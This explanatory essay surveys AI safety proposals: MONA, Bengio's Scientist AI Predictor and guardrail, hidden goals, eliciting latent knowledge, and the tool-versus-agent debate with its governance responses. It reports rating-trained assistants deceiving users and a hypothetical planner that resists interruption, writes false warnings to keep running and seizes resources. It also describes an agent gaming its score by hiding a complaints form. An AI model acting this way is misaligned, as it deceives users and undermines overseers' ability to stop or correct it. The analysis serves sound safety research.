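A developer could replace users' ratings with those of paid experts. An expert doesn't need to hear that someone else's gambling is under control, so the wish for reassurance has much less influence on the ratings. The assistant also usually knows nothing about the expert who will rate it, so it can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses, though it can still exploit weaknesses that most experts share. An expert who sees only the conversation can't tell that a booking failed, and would give the false confirmation a good rating just as the user did. Expert time is also expensive, whereas users rate answers for free.

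Hiding information about users is an easier way to limit targeting, and Carroll argued that any memory of a user can help a model exploit that person. But the tests with identical opening messages show that an assistant can still learn a lot about the user from the conversation itself.

Another possibility is to ask users for their ratings later, when they know how the advice turned out. Suppose users would rate three replies to a failed restaurant booking as follows:

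| Reply | Rating at once | Rating after the planned dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that the booking failed | 4 | 6 |
| Falsely confirms the booking | 9 | 1 |
| Talks the user out of going | 7 | 7 |

The delay makes the lie the worst choice instead of the best. It doesn't help with the third reply, because a user who stayed at home never learns that anything went wrong. Likewise, people may still be pleased a month later with a chatbot that convinced them they were right in a quarrel. Delayed ratings would count regrets like those of some Claude users, but they miss harms that the user never recognises.

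Rewarding an assistant for how satisfied someone is six months later can also create a new incentive to give answers that gradually make the person dependent on the assistant or easier to please. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. But the training was unstable, and they expected manipulation over longer periods to become more effective as methods improved.

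*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep some foresight without rewarding later outcomes. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and the rewards that follow,

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA credits it only with

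$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}.$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's approval, based on how much the overseer expects the step to help later. So training doesn't reward a step for consequences the overseer failed to foresee.

A savings adviser that talks to a customer every week might falsely warn in the first week that other advisers are dishonest. By the tenth week, the customer might have stopped asking anyone else and give the adviser top marks. Ordinary training would reward the warning partly for that later rating. Under MONA, the reward for the warning depends only on the overseer's judgment of it in the first week, so the warning gets no reward for the dependence it creates over the following weeks.

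The overseer can still misjudge a single step. *MONA* accepts this, and argues that one-step problems are easier to address than schemes spread over many steps. In two of the four uses that Williams and colleagues studied, therapy talk and political questions, the assistant gave only one reply. There were no later rewards to remove, so MONA would have made no difference if the same users had acted as the overseer. MONA would help more with risky actions, where users gave the good ratings after taking the risk, as long as the overseer disapproved of encouraging them to take it.

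MONA also doesn't reward strategies whose value the overseer can't see. If a tutor sets a strange-looking exercise that would help a student a month later, but the overseer doesn't understand how it would help, the tutor gets no credit for it.

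## Training a predictor that has no stake in what follows from its answers

MONA removes later rewards from an assistant's training, but an overseer's approval still shapes every answer. The Scientist AI removes that approval as well. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is developing it with LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor is not trained to hold a conversation or to please its users.

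In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces unintended goals in current AI systems to two stages of training, both of which the Scientist AI replaces. Language models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so they reproduce those goals too. Developers then reward the models for whatever human raters approve of, which can include flattery.

### Recording who said what

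Before training, a program rewrites the source text, recording measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of executed code as facts. It records everything else as a "communication act", meaning a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Fornasiere and colleagues consider an internet filled with pages stating that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would mostly learn about the people who make it.

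The Predictor still has to estimate whether each claim is true. For example, suppose that a food supplement has a 10% chance of working. There is a 95% chance that its seller would advertise that it works if it does, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The advertisement then raises the chance that the supplement works to only 10.5%, since the seller would probably have made the claim anyway. Suppose a careful trial also reports a benefit, which had an 80% chance of happening if the supplement works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The chance that it works rises to about 65%. A network that imitated text about the supplement might repeat the advertisement if more pages carried it than mentioned the trial.

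This calculation is Bayesian updating, and the Predictor's training target is the same calculation for every statement it can receive. If $P_0$ is the starting set of probabilities (the prior) and $D_n$ is the fixed dataset of $n$ records, the target for a statement $y$ in context $x$ is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

No computer can calculate $P_n(y \mid x)$ exactly for a realistic dataset, so the Predictor's answer, $Q(y \mid x)$, only approximates it. Training uses a penalty that falls to zero only when $Q$ equals $P_n$ on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a target honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on the answer's effects, although an honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

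The Predictor can answer directly, or it can use a second network called the Explainer. The Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the question, such as "the trial was well run". The Predictor then estimates how likely each one is and what would follow from it, and the system averages the results. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it only proposes statements for the Predictor to evaluate.

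### Deciding what to release

The Predictor doesn't publish anything itself. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to release, and people can read and audit that code. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail, by asking how likely a harm $H$ would be if the system released the answer and how likely it would be if the system stayed silent. The scaffold withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds reaches a threshold $\alpha$:

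$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the chance at 55%. It also gives a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause a harm on the designers' list, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

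Log-odds emphasise relative increases when risks are small. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% scores 0.70, but one that raises it from 50% to 60% scores only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds ten times as many percentage points of risk. The rule also relies on silence being safe, which may not be true for someone who has swallowed poison and asks which antidote to take. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

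### Consequence-invariant training

The Predictor's training must not depend on the consequences of its answers, although the guardrail is designed to assess them. Training is consequence-invariant if it never selects or adjusts a system because of its answers' effects on the world. This rule applies to the penalty, how each update changes the network, and the choice among saved versions of the network.

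Suppose engineers have two versions of a Predictor that forecasts bank runs. They may test both on the fixed dataset and keep the version whose probabilities fit it better, but they must not publish forecasts from both for a month and keep the more accurate version, because that could reward a version for causing runs.

The rule also forbids engineers from keeping a version because its forecasts led to good outcomes, such as fewer bank failures, since even that would reward a network for steering events. Engineers may record what happened after a forecast and include those records in the dataset for a later training run, and the later Predictor then learns from them as it would from any other history.

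Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule, based on symmetry. In a simplified form of their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each minute. If the Predictor announces any chance between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, that becomes the true chance. A Predictor could therefore guide the marker to +5 while making only correct forecasts, by announcing 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

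Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them alike. If $z$ is the marker's position, then

$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z).$$

This rule requires a forecast of 50% at position 0, so the scheme for reaching +5 breaks it. But a Predictor could still guide the marker to 0 by announcing 25% at +3 and 75% at −3, because this treats both sides alike. The researchers acknowledge this gap and say it is difficult to test from the outside whether a training process has the symmetry.

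### Predicting the effects of its own answers

A guardrail must predict the effects of an answer. The Predictor learns to do this by treating each released answer as an intervention, an event set by someone outside the model. During training, it estimates what would happen if the system announced a probability of 3%, 50% or 100%, regardless of what the system would actually announce. Its penalty depends on how well these estimates match what the data support. It may learn that announcing a 100% chance of a bank run would make one very likely, but making that announcement would not reduce its penalty.

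The network needs evidence about how people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, harmless situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that ensuring accurate estimates for answers the system never gives "remains an open problem".

If several forecasts would each come true once announced, the scaffold chooses one by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig would avoid the choice by reporting a set of probabilities instead. Choosing by a written rule openly steers events, but people can at least inspect the rule.

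### The safety bound

Training might still produce a bad Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They group Predictors into "loss bands", so that all those in a band have nearly the same training penalty, and they prove that

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

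$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share in any band. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Training penalty | Dangerous share before training | Training multiplies it by | Dangerous share after training | Chance that training ends here |
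|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 million | 2 | 1 in 5 million | 0% |
| Medium | 1 in 1 million | 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 10% |
| Low | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, so the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 1,000. The actual chance is about 1 in 71,000. The bound is higher because it multiplies the worst share by the worst multiplier, which come from different bands. If training multiplied the share in the low band by ten million, a tenth of the Predictors there would be dangerous. The bound would then be 10, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

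The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the result depends on whether both quantities are small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under stated conditions. The theorem doesn't give a number for that chance, and nobody can currently compute either quantity directly.

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 mistakes would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

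They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and a neural network's mistakes are probably not independent. If one Predictor in 10,000 rated any reply in a sympathetic tone as safe, that single fault could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the dangerous share would then be at least 1 in 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the researchers note that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant mistakes barely affected the training penalty.

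A random network is very unlikely to pursue a complicated harmful plan, but nearly all random networks are useless. $R_{\text{shell}}$ also covers the rare ones that happen to predict well, and those might be capable of much more. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need the stronger claim that even these networks are unlikely to be dangerous. They suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. This search could refute the claim by finding many, but it could not prove it.

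The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that consequence-invariant training doesn't reward Predictors for being dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors if they happened to share a feature that it does reward. The argument gives good reason to expect less danger than from training on users' approval, but it doesn't show how much less.

A separate assumption is that an ideal Predictor, one that matched $P_n$ exactly, would be safe behind the guardrail. This could fail because small risks can add up across answers. Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-million chance, and each of 1,000 answers raises its log-odds by 0.01. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would release them all, but if the increases added together, the chance would rise to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system would need to show how risks combine, perhaps by limiting the total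 risk across its answers.

### Hidden goals

A common worry is that predicting well may require pursuing goals. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant summarised the argument that the best predictor will probably choose its outputs for the effects they will have, because that method works on so many problems. Another objected that developers normally fit a predictor to past observations and then extrapolate, which is quite different from confining a goal-seeking machine and asking it for forecasts.

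Bengio and colleagues don't rule out such a goal inside the network. They reply that it would do serious harm only if the network made many coordinated errors on the guardrail's questions. These errors would raise the training penalty, and nothing in training would reward them. They also require that a minimum share of the training questions be about harm.

This reply is strongest for questions that resemble those in training. A network with a hidden goal could answer all of those accurately, and so have as low a measured penalty as an honest network, but go wrong on unfamiliar questions. It would need some way to tell the two situations apart. In an experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models while the models processed one sentence of a text. The models could identify which sentence was affected, often with perfect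 accuracy. One kind of disturbance imitated dropout, a common training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use such traces to recognise that it is being trained. They did not test a Scientist AI Predictor.

### Information the system cannot put into words

A network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. In 2021, Paul Christiano and two colleagues described the problem of extracting this information, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a network learns from medical scans and doctors' diagnoses. When asked whether a patient has cancer, it could report whether the scan shows cancer or what a doctor would conclude from it. The two answers agree whenever the doctor is right, so those cases can't show which one the network has learned to give. They differ when the doctor would miss a tumour that the network has detected.

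The Scientist AI treats "the doctor diagnosed cancer" and "the patient has cancer" as separate statements. The second has to help explain the diagnosis, later scans and the patient's eventual illness, so it should keep referring to the disease. This works if the dataset contains evidence that exposes doctors' mistakes. If it doesn't, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to give an uncertain answer, but they rely on the untested assumption that training will produce one.

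They also expect the Explainer to help, because if it offers a plausible explanation that doesn't support the answer, the probabilities will be inconsistent and training will penalise the inconsistency. But they concede that a network may hold information that no sentence expresses, which the Explainer could never bring out. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. A guardrail that withholds the crucial fact could still approve a harmful action, so his safety claim again depends on such failures being too uncoordinated to cause the harm.

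### Limited data and computing power

A real Predictor will fall short of $P_n$ because computing power is limited. Bengio and colleagues argue that the resulting errors create no reward for steering the world, and that a cautious scaffold can allow for them with lower thresholds and more refusals. A simpler result doesn't require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches $P_n$, so the system becomes as safe as an ideal Predictor behind the same guardrail. This result doesn't cover real Predictors, whose training must stop before that point.

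More computing power can't make up for missing data. Suppose a new solvent damages the liver after ten years, and nobody has used it for more than two. An ideal Predictor might conclude, correctly given the records, that the risk is low, and the guardrail would then release a recommendation to use the solvent. Under the theorem, this Predictor would not count as dangerous, because danger is measured by $P_n$ and not by what actually happens.

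### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to hidden goals in the Predictor itself. They say that it does not establish safety against:

- people who deliberately use honest predictions to do harm;
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- a prior or dataset that someone has designed to produce harmful predictions;
- questions written to trick the system;
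- AI agents built on top of the Predictor;
- several Predictors that interact.

Some of these gaps are large. The toxin example shows that an honest answer can be dangerous, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that developers will have to restrict access. The theorem about the Predictor also doesn't provide guarantees for agents, which matters because Bengio plans to build one. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he said that a program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. He believes a modified form of training can give such an agent similar guarantees.

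### Criticism and tests

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that the proposal doesn't consider what would happen if it succeeded, that it would run into the same alignment failures as agents, and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. Wiblin reports that other critics worry the design would be less sound in practice than on paper and might arrive too late to matter.

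By November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of a trained Scientist AI Predictor. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested one of the ideas behind it on seven existing language models, none of which had received this kind of training. If a predictor is consistent, its direct answer should match the average over possible explanations:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

For example, a model given a news source's track record might estimate a 70% chance that a new report is true. In response to separate questions, it might estimate a 60% chance that the source is careful, and a 90% chance that the report is true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. Together, these estimates imply a 74% chance that the report is true, which is slightly inconsistent with the original 70%.

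Potash asked each model 1,590 such questions, each in a separate conversation and with a known correct probability. Some questions came in three wordings, to distinguish lasting contradictions from random variation. The gaps below are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

| Model | Average gap between direct and implied answers | Gap that persisted across wordings | Average error of direct answer |
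|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent gaps for Claude Opus, Grok and GLM could be due to chance. (A persistent gap can exceed the average one because Potash calculated it differently, in a way that gives large gaps more weight.)

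Within every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors, which supports treating contradictions as a warning sign when nobody knows the right answer. But GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were far more consistent than accurate, so a consistent set of answers can still be wrong. Averaging over explanations didn't reliably improve accuracy. When Gemini's direct answer clearly disagreed with its average over explanations, the average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, but for DeepSeek and Claude Haiku the direct answer tended to be better. The Scientist AI's training might improve on these results, since it penalises such contradictions directly.

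LawZero wants to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. The chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing power in July 2026 to train and evaluate the main components, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Cost may affect which version gets built. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of Wiblin's interview, but training a Predictor from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Retraining an existing language model would be much cheaper, and Bengio and colleagues think such experiments could provide useful evidence. But their design starts from a random network, and the argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ relies on that. A model that has already learned to imitate people might start with a much larger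 share of dangerous Predictors, so that argument wouldn't explain a safe result from the cheaper version.

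## Whether a very capable adviser can stay a tool

Gwern, an independent writer on technology and statistics, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a company selling only a predictor with no stake in its answers would usually lose customers to one selling an agent. Gwern's reasons were that agents save their users time and that the choices that make a system an agent also make it better at answering questions.

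### How much time a person costs

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only one part gets faster. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a decision takes, and a machine does the rest $s$ times faster than before, the whole decision speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each trade takes, improving the program can at most double the firm's trading speed. A rival without an overseer doesn't have this limit.

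The argument is much weaker for slow decisions. If a laboratory tests a drug for five years after a committee spends a day deciding whether to start, removing the committee saves one day in about 1,800. But a person's share of the time grows as the machine improves. Someone who takes 1% of the time today will take half of it once the rest of the process runs 99 times faster.

Gwern also argued that the person eventually stops adding anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. But a chess program has the same objective as its partner, which is to win. With other programs, a person who can't improve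 on the plans may still notice that the objective is wrong, for example when a plan leaves a remote valley without an ambulance.

Competition can also change how an adviser chooses its advice, even if giving advice is still all it does. YouTube used to choose recommendations by predicting which video someone would watch next. It then adopted reinforcement learning, which also credits each recommendation for what the viewer does afterwards. Gwern quotes a 2019 talk in which the method's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state." The system still only recommended videos, but it now chose them partly for their effect on viewers.

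### Choosing what to compute and learn

Gwern's second argument is that a system gives better answers if it can choose what to compute, look up and learn. Suppose engineers want to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which an alloy cracks. Each test shows only whether a sample cracked. If they choose every test temperature in advance, they need 999 tests. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start at 500 degrees and halve the range with each test, so it needs only ten.

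Gwern also cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no human plays them. Gwern concludes that a tool could be dangerous simply because it is stupid outside routine use.

His examples run from choices inside a single calculation to choices that affect people, and they carry different risks of manipulation:

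| What the system chooses | What usually guides the choice | Does this reward steering people? |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of a question to concentrate on | Accuracy on old data | No |
| How long to keep calculating | Accuracy and computing cost | No |
| Which stored records to study | Expected learning | No |
| Which new data to request | Expected learning | Possibly, if people must agree to the request |
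| Which kinds of answer to repeat | Users' reactions | Yes |

An honest tool could therefore have many of the abilities on Gwern's list. Karnofsky's argument allows his tool to direct its own calculations. In the last row, training on users' ratings taught Williams and colleagues' assistants to deceive people.

Gwern thought Google Maps already belonged in that row. He assumed that Google constantly experiments on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. The company also collects data from drivers after its directions have changed the traffic. He suggested that the service might be a "secret agent", whose real objective is hidden from its users. He offered no evidence about the experiments. But if Google keeps whichever display brings people back most often, Google Maps does not meet the condition that made Karnofsky's example safe.

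### The proof that agents can match tools

Gwern also gave what he called a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can decide to do nothing except answer questions, so every method available to a tool is also available to an agent. If $T$ is the set of methods open to a tool, $A$ is the larger set open to an agent, and $S$ is the score, then

$$\max_{\pi \in A} S(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} S(\pi).$$

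The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern noted that a real agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough future for the benefits of experimenting to outweigh the losses. A system that learned drug doses by trying them on patients might eventually outperform one that had read old trials, but no hospital would accept the mistakes it made in its first year. The best tool can also equal the best agent, and Gwern allowed that someone might accept the proof and still think tools are as intelligent as agents.

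The inequality is also about the score, which may differ from what people want. Suppose a shop scores a system by how few complaints it receives. A tool suggests better replies to customers, which cuts complaints from 100 a week to 60. An agent could do the same, but it could also hide the complaints form, cutting complaints to zero. This would give the agent a better score but leave customers worse off. The proof gives a reason to expect agents to score higher on whatever measure a company uses, but their extra options make a badly chosen measure more dangerous.

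### Planners that invent their own methods

Karnofsky had imagined a prediction function of human quality running on faster hardware. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue that this would not be enough to beat human experts. A program can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns will do, but it also needs a way to choose which sequences to try. People took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing code that works quite differently from a human mind. Faster human intuition would not have found that program. A planner that improved on their solution would have to do original research and write its own code.

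AI systems now do original research. One of them wrote OpenAI's 2026 proof about the exponent of matrix multiplication. That system only had to produce a proof, which a separate program could check, so a system can invent new methods without having power over the world. But when it does invent them, its programmers no longer know in advance how the search will proceed, and Karnofsky relied on that knowledge when he separated the calculation from its display.

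In passages from *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom described how such a search could go wrong. A sophisticated program may plan its own work, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. Its internal goal is to find an acceptable answer in time, so it might plan to begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Bostrom expected plans like this to appear once the software was capable enough.

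Karnofsky's tool cannot carry out that plan, but it can display text that influences people. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program can write progress notes while it works, and its search ranks every step, including the notes, by how likely it makes the program to finish. A note reading "stopping now could endanger patients" would rank above "the current draft is good enough", whichever is true, because administrators who read the first would let the program run. The final schedule might still contain nothing misleading. The programmers could prevent the false warning by limiting the search to calculations and using a fixed routine to write the notes.

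Bostrom suggested that if a tool needs such powerful internal searches, it might be better to build an agent on purpose, because programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine its output. Gwern thought the danger was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text.

### What the safer designs give up

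Karnofsky's answer was to keep the data fixed, or to have a person approve any request for more. The alloy example shows how much work this adds. Nine evenly spaced tests divide the range into ten parts, so three batches of nine are enough to find the temperature.

| Arrangement | Tests | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan fixed in advance | 999 | 1 |
| Nine tests at a time | 27 | 3 |
| One test at a time | 10 | 10 |

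With three approvals, the engineers keep most of the benefit. The rule therefore suits laboratory work, where each test takes long enough for someone to read the next proposal. It is impractical for choices that a system makes thousands of times a second, such as which stored record to study next, though those choices seldom need approval. Whoever approves a request also relies on the system's explanation of why it needs the data, and that explanation can mislead like any other summary.

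Bengio and colleagues would let a system pursue goals only through separate code that people can read. Their Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a scheme over several answers. Gwern counted external memory among the things that make AI systems more capable, but since the Predictor can't keep notes between questions, the separate code would have to store them.

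The design also prevents the Predictor from learning quickly from experience. AlphaGo improved because training rewarded moves that led to a win, but the Predictor can learn from the results of its answers only when engineers train a new version. If they do that twice a year, a rival system that learns every day would have about 180 chances to correct a mistake before the Predictor had one.

People may also learn less from readable code than they expect. Tallinn's imagined loop, which gets the next internet packet from a predictor and sends it, needs only a few lines of code, but reading them wouldn't show what the packets would do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and means of acting, and that the design leaves out the goals and greatly limits the means. But it acknowledges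 that unexpected agentic behaviour could still arise in several subtle ways.

### The predictions and what happened

Karnofsky said in 2012 that a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI. Eleven years later, the LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked how accurate that had been. At the time, ChatGPT mainly answered questions. One commenter credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing such systems, but thought Gwern was ultimately proving right because companies were turning them into agents as fast as they could.

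Another commenter thought events had weakened an older fear about absurd answers. In a story from 2017, a machine told to fill a cauldron takes the order too literally, with disastrous results. The commenter expected a robot running on a language model to fill the cauldron and stop when asked, because models had learned from human text what people usually mean by a request. The commenter added that this didn't settle worries about deception, and someone else warned that a chatbot might deceive people by choosing which of its actions they see.

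As of late 2026, the leading models work as agents for long stretches, and Gwern's forecast about demand looks right. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured part of this change by studying 177,436 small programs that agents can call on. Some let an agent read data, some help it analyse data, and others let it act, for example by editing files or sending emails. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the programs for acting rose from 27% to 65% of use, which Stein estimated from downloads. Downloads show what agents are equipped to do, but not whether anyone ran the programs. The study also leaves out people who only chat with a model, so it doesn't show how much of all AI use involves agents.

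About 90% of the downloads were for software work, where people can often test the result. Stein also points out that agents have deleted live databases because they had the means to, whereas a misaligned agent limited to reasoning could deceive its users but not act itself. Removing the power to act therefore prevents one kind of harm but not manipulative answers.

Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate calculation from execution. The same model can answer in a chat window or run commands on a computer, depending on how someone sets it up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and proposes certificates that state how autonomous an agent is. But when the separation is only a setting, any customer can reverse it. The separation also can't undo earlier training. If a developer has rewarded a model for completing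 tasks, its chat answers still come from a system selected for its results, and Karnofsky's argument for honesty does not cover such a system.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that a system could in theory have superhuman abilities without being an agent, but expects the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous.

People may also lose control to a system that never acts. In the mathematical model of *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), people who are unsure of their goals tend to let a powerful tool set their policy, and they become the instruments that carry it out. To regain control, they would have to learn the tool's goals and methods, which may be far too complicated. The model includes no deception, so a town council that always adopts the program's budget would fit it even if every figure were honest.

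### Keeping AI as tools by law

If competition favours agents, governments could change its rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed safety standards based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. The requirements become stricter as a system becomes strong in more of these properties.

| Strong in | What the developer needs before release |
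|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| One | Safety audits |
| Two | An approved estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| All three | A formal proof that people can control the system and switch it off |

A further tier would ban any system that used more than $10^{27}$ calculations in training, or more than $10^{20}$ a second in use, until countries agreed to lift the limit. The institute defines Tool AI as AI that people can control with the degree of assurance its tier requires.

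A system that answers questions expertly on any subject is highly capable and general. If a customer adds a loop that lets it act for days without supervision, it becomes highly autonomous too, although the model itself hasn't changed. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous, and suggests training systems that plan poorly, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Such an oracle would be a poor adviser, since most people who want advice are asking what to do.

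Neither definition of a tool rules out manipulation, since an assistant could flatter its users every day and still switch off when told. Aguirre acknowledges this, and lists personalised persuasion, attention capture and manipulation as a "significant threat" that would remain if the world built only tools. He thinks companies will almost certainly use more AI for these purposes. When he asks whether people could manage powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe". His remedies include rules on privacy and manipulation, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

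That last idea has gained wider support. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that a coalition including the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups endorsed the 34 principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. One principle would hold AI systems in health, finance, law and therapy to the same duties as human professionals, including informed consent and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Unlike a ban on AI systems taking actions, these duties address why an adviser might mislead people. A company could easily disclose that an investment fund pays it commission, but it might not know that training on ratings had taught its assistant to manipulate one user in fifty.

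Aguirre also wants to make agents more expensive through liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even without proof that they had been careless. He continued the argument in *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026). Donline (2026), a blog by a signatory of the declaration, describes one part of the plan as a framework that gives companies a financial reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents.

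Suppose an AI system makes a $200,000 mistake once in every 20,000 decisions, and a reviewer who costs $5 per decision catches 60% of these mistakes. The reviewer then prevents an average of $6 of harm per decision, so a company that has to pay for all the harm saves money by keeping the reviewer. If customers bear half the harm, the reviewer saves the company only $3 per decision, and the company saves money by dropping the reviewer. Liability works less well against manipulation, because people who never realise that an adviser misled them don't make claims.

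The institute says that tools built for specific problems can provide almost all the benefits people want from more general AI. Bostrom had objected in *Superintelligence* that the economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before the work was finished. Drexler instead expected narrow systems to win economically despite the advantages of agents. Aguirre accepts that some cures would come later without more powerful AI, but thinks the safety is worth the delay.

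Gwern objects that somebody will always choose agents, especially in war. He notes that the US military had promised to keep a person in control of armed drones, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people would only audit afterwards. The institute replies that an uncontrollable AI would threaten the country that built it more than any rival, so countries will want to stop one another from building it. That is a good reason not to build a machine that would escape control, but it gives a country little reason to give up an agent that is somewhat riskier than a tool and much faster. Aguirre expects limits on computing to become harder to enforce as hardware gets cheaper, and defends his plan partly as a way to gain time.
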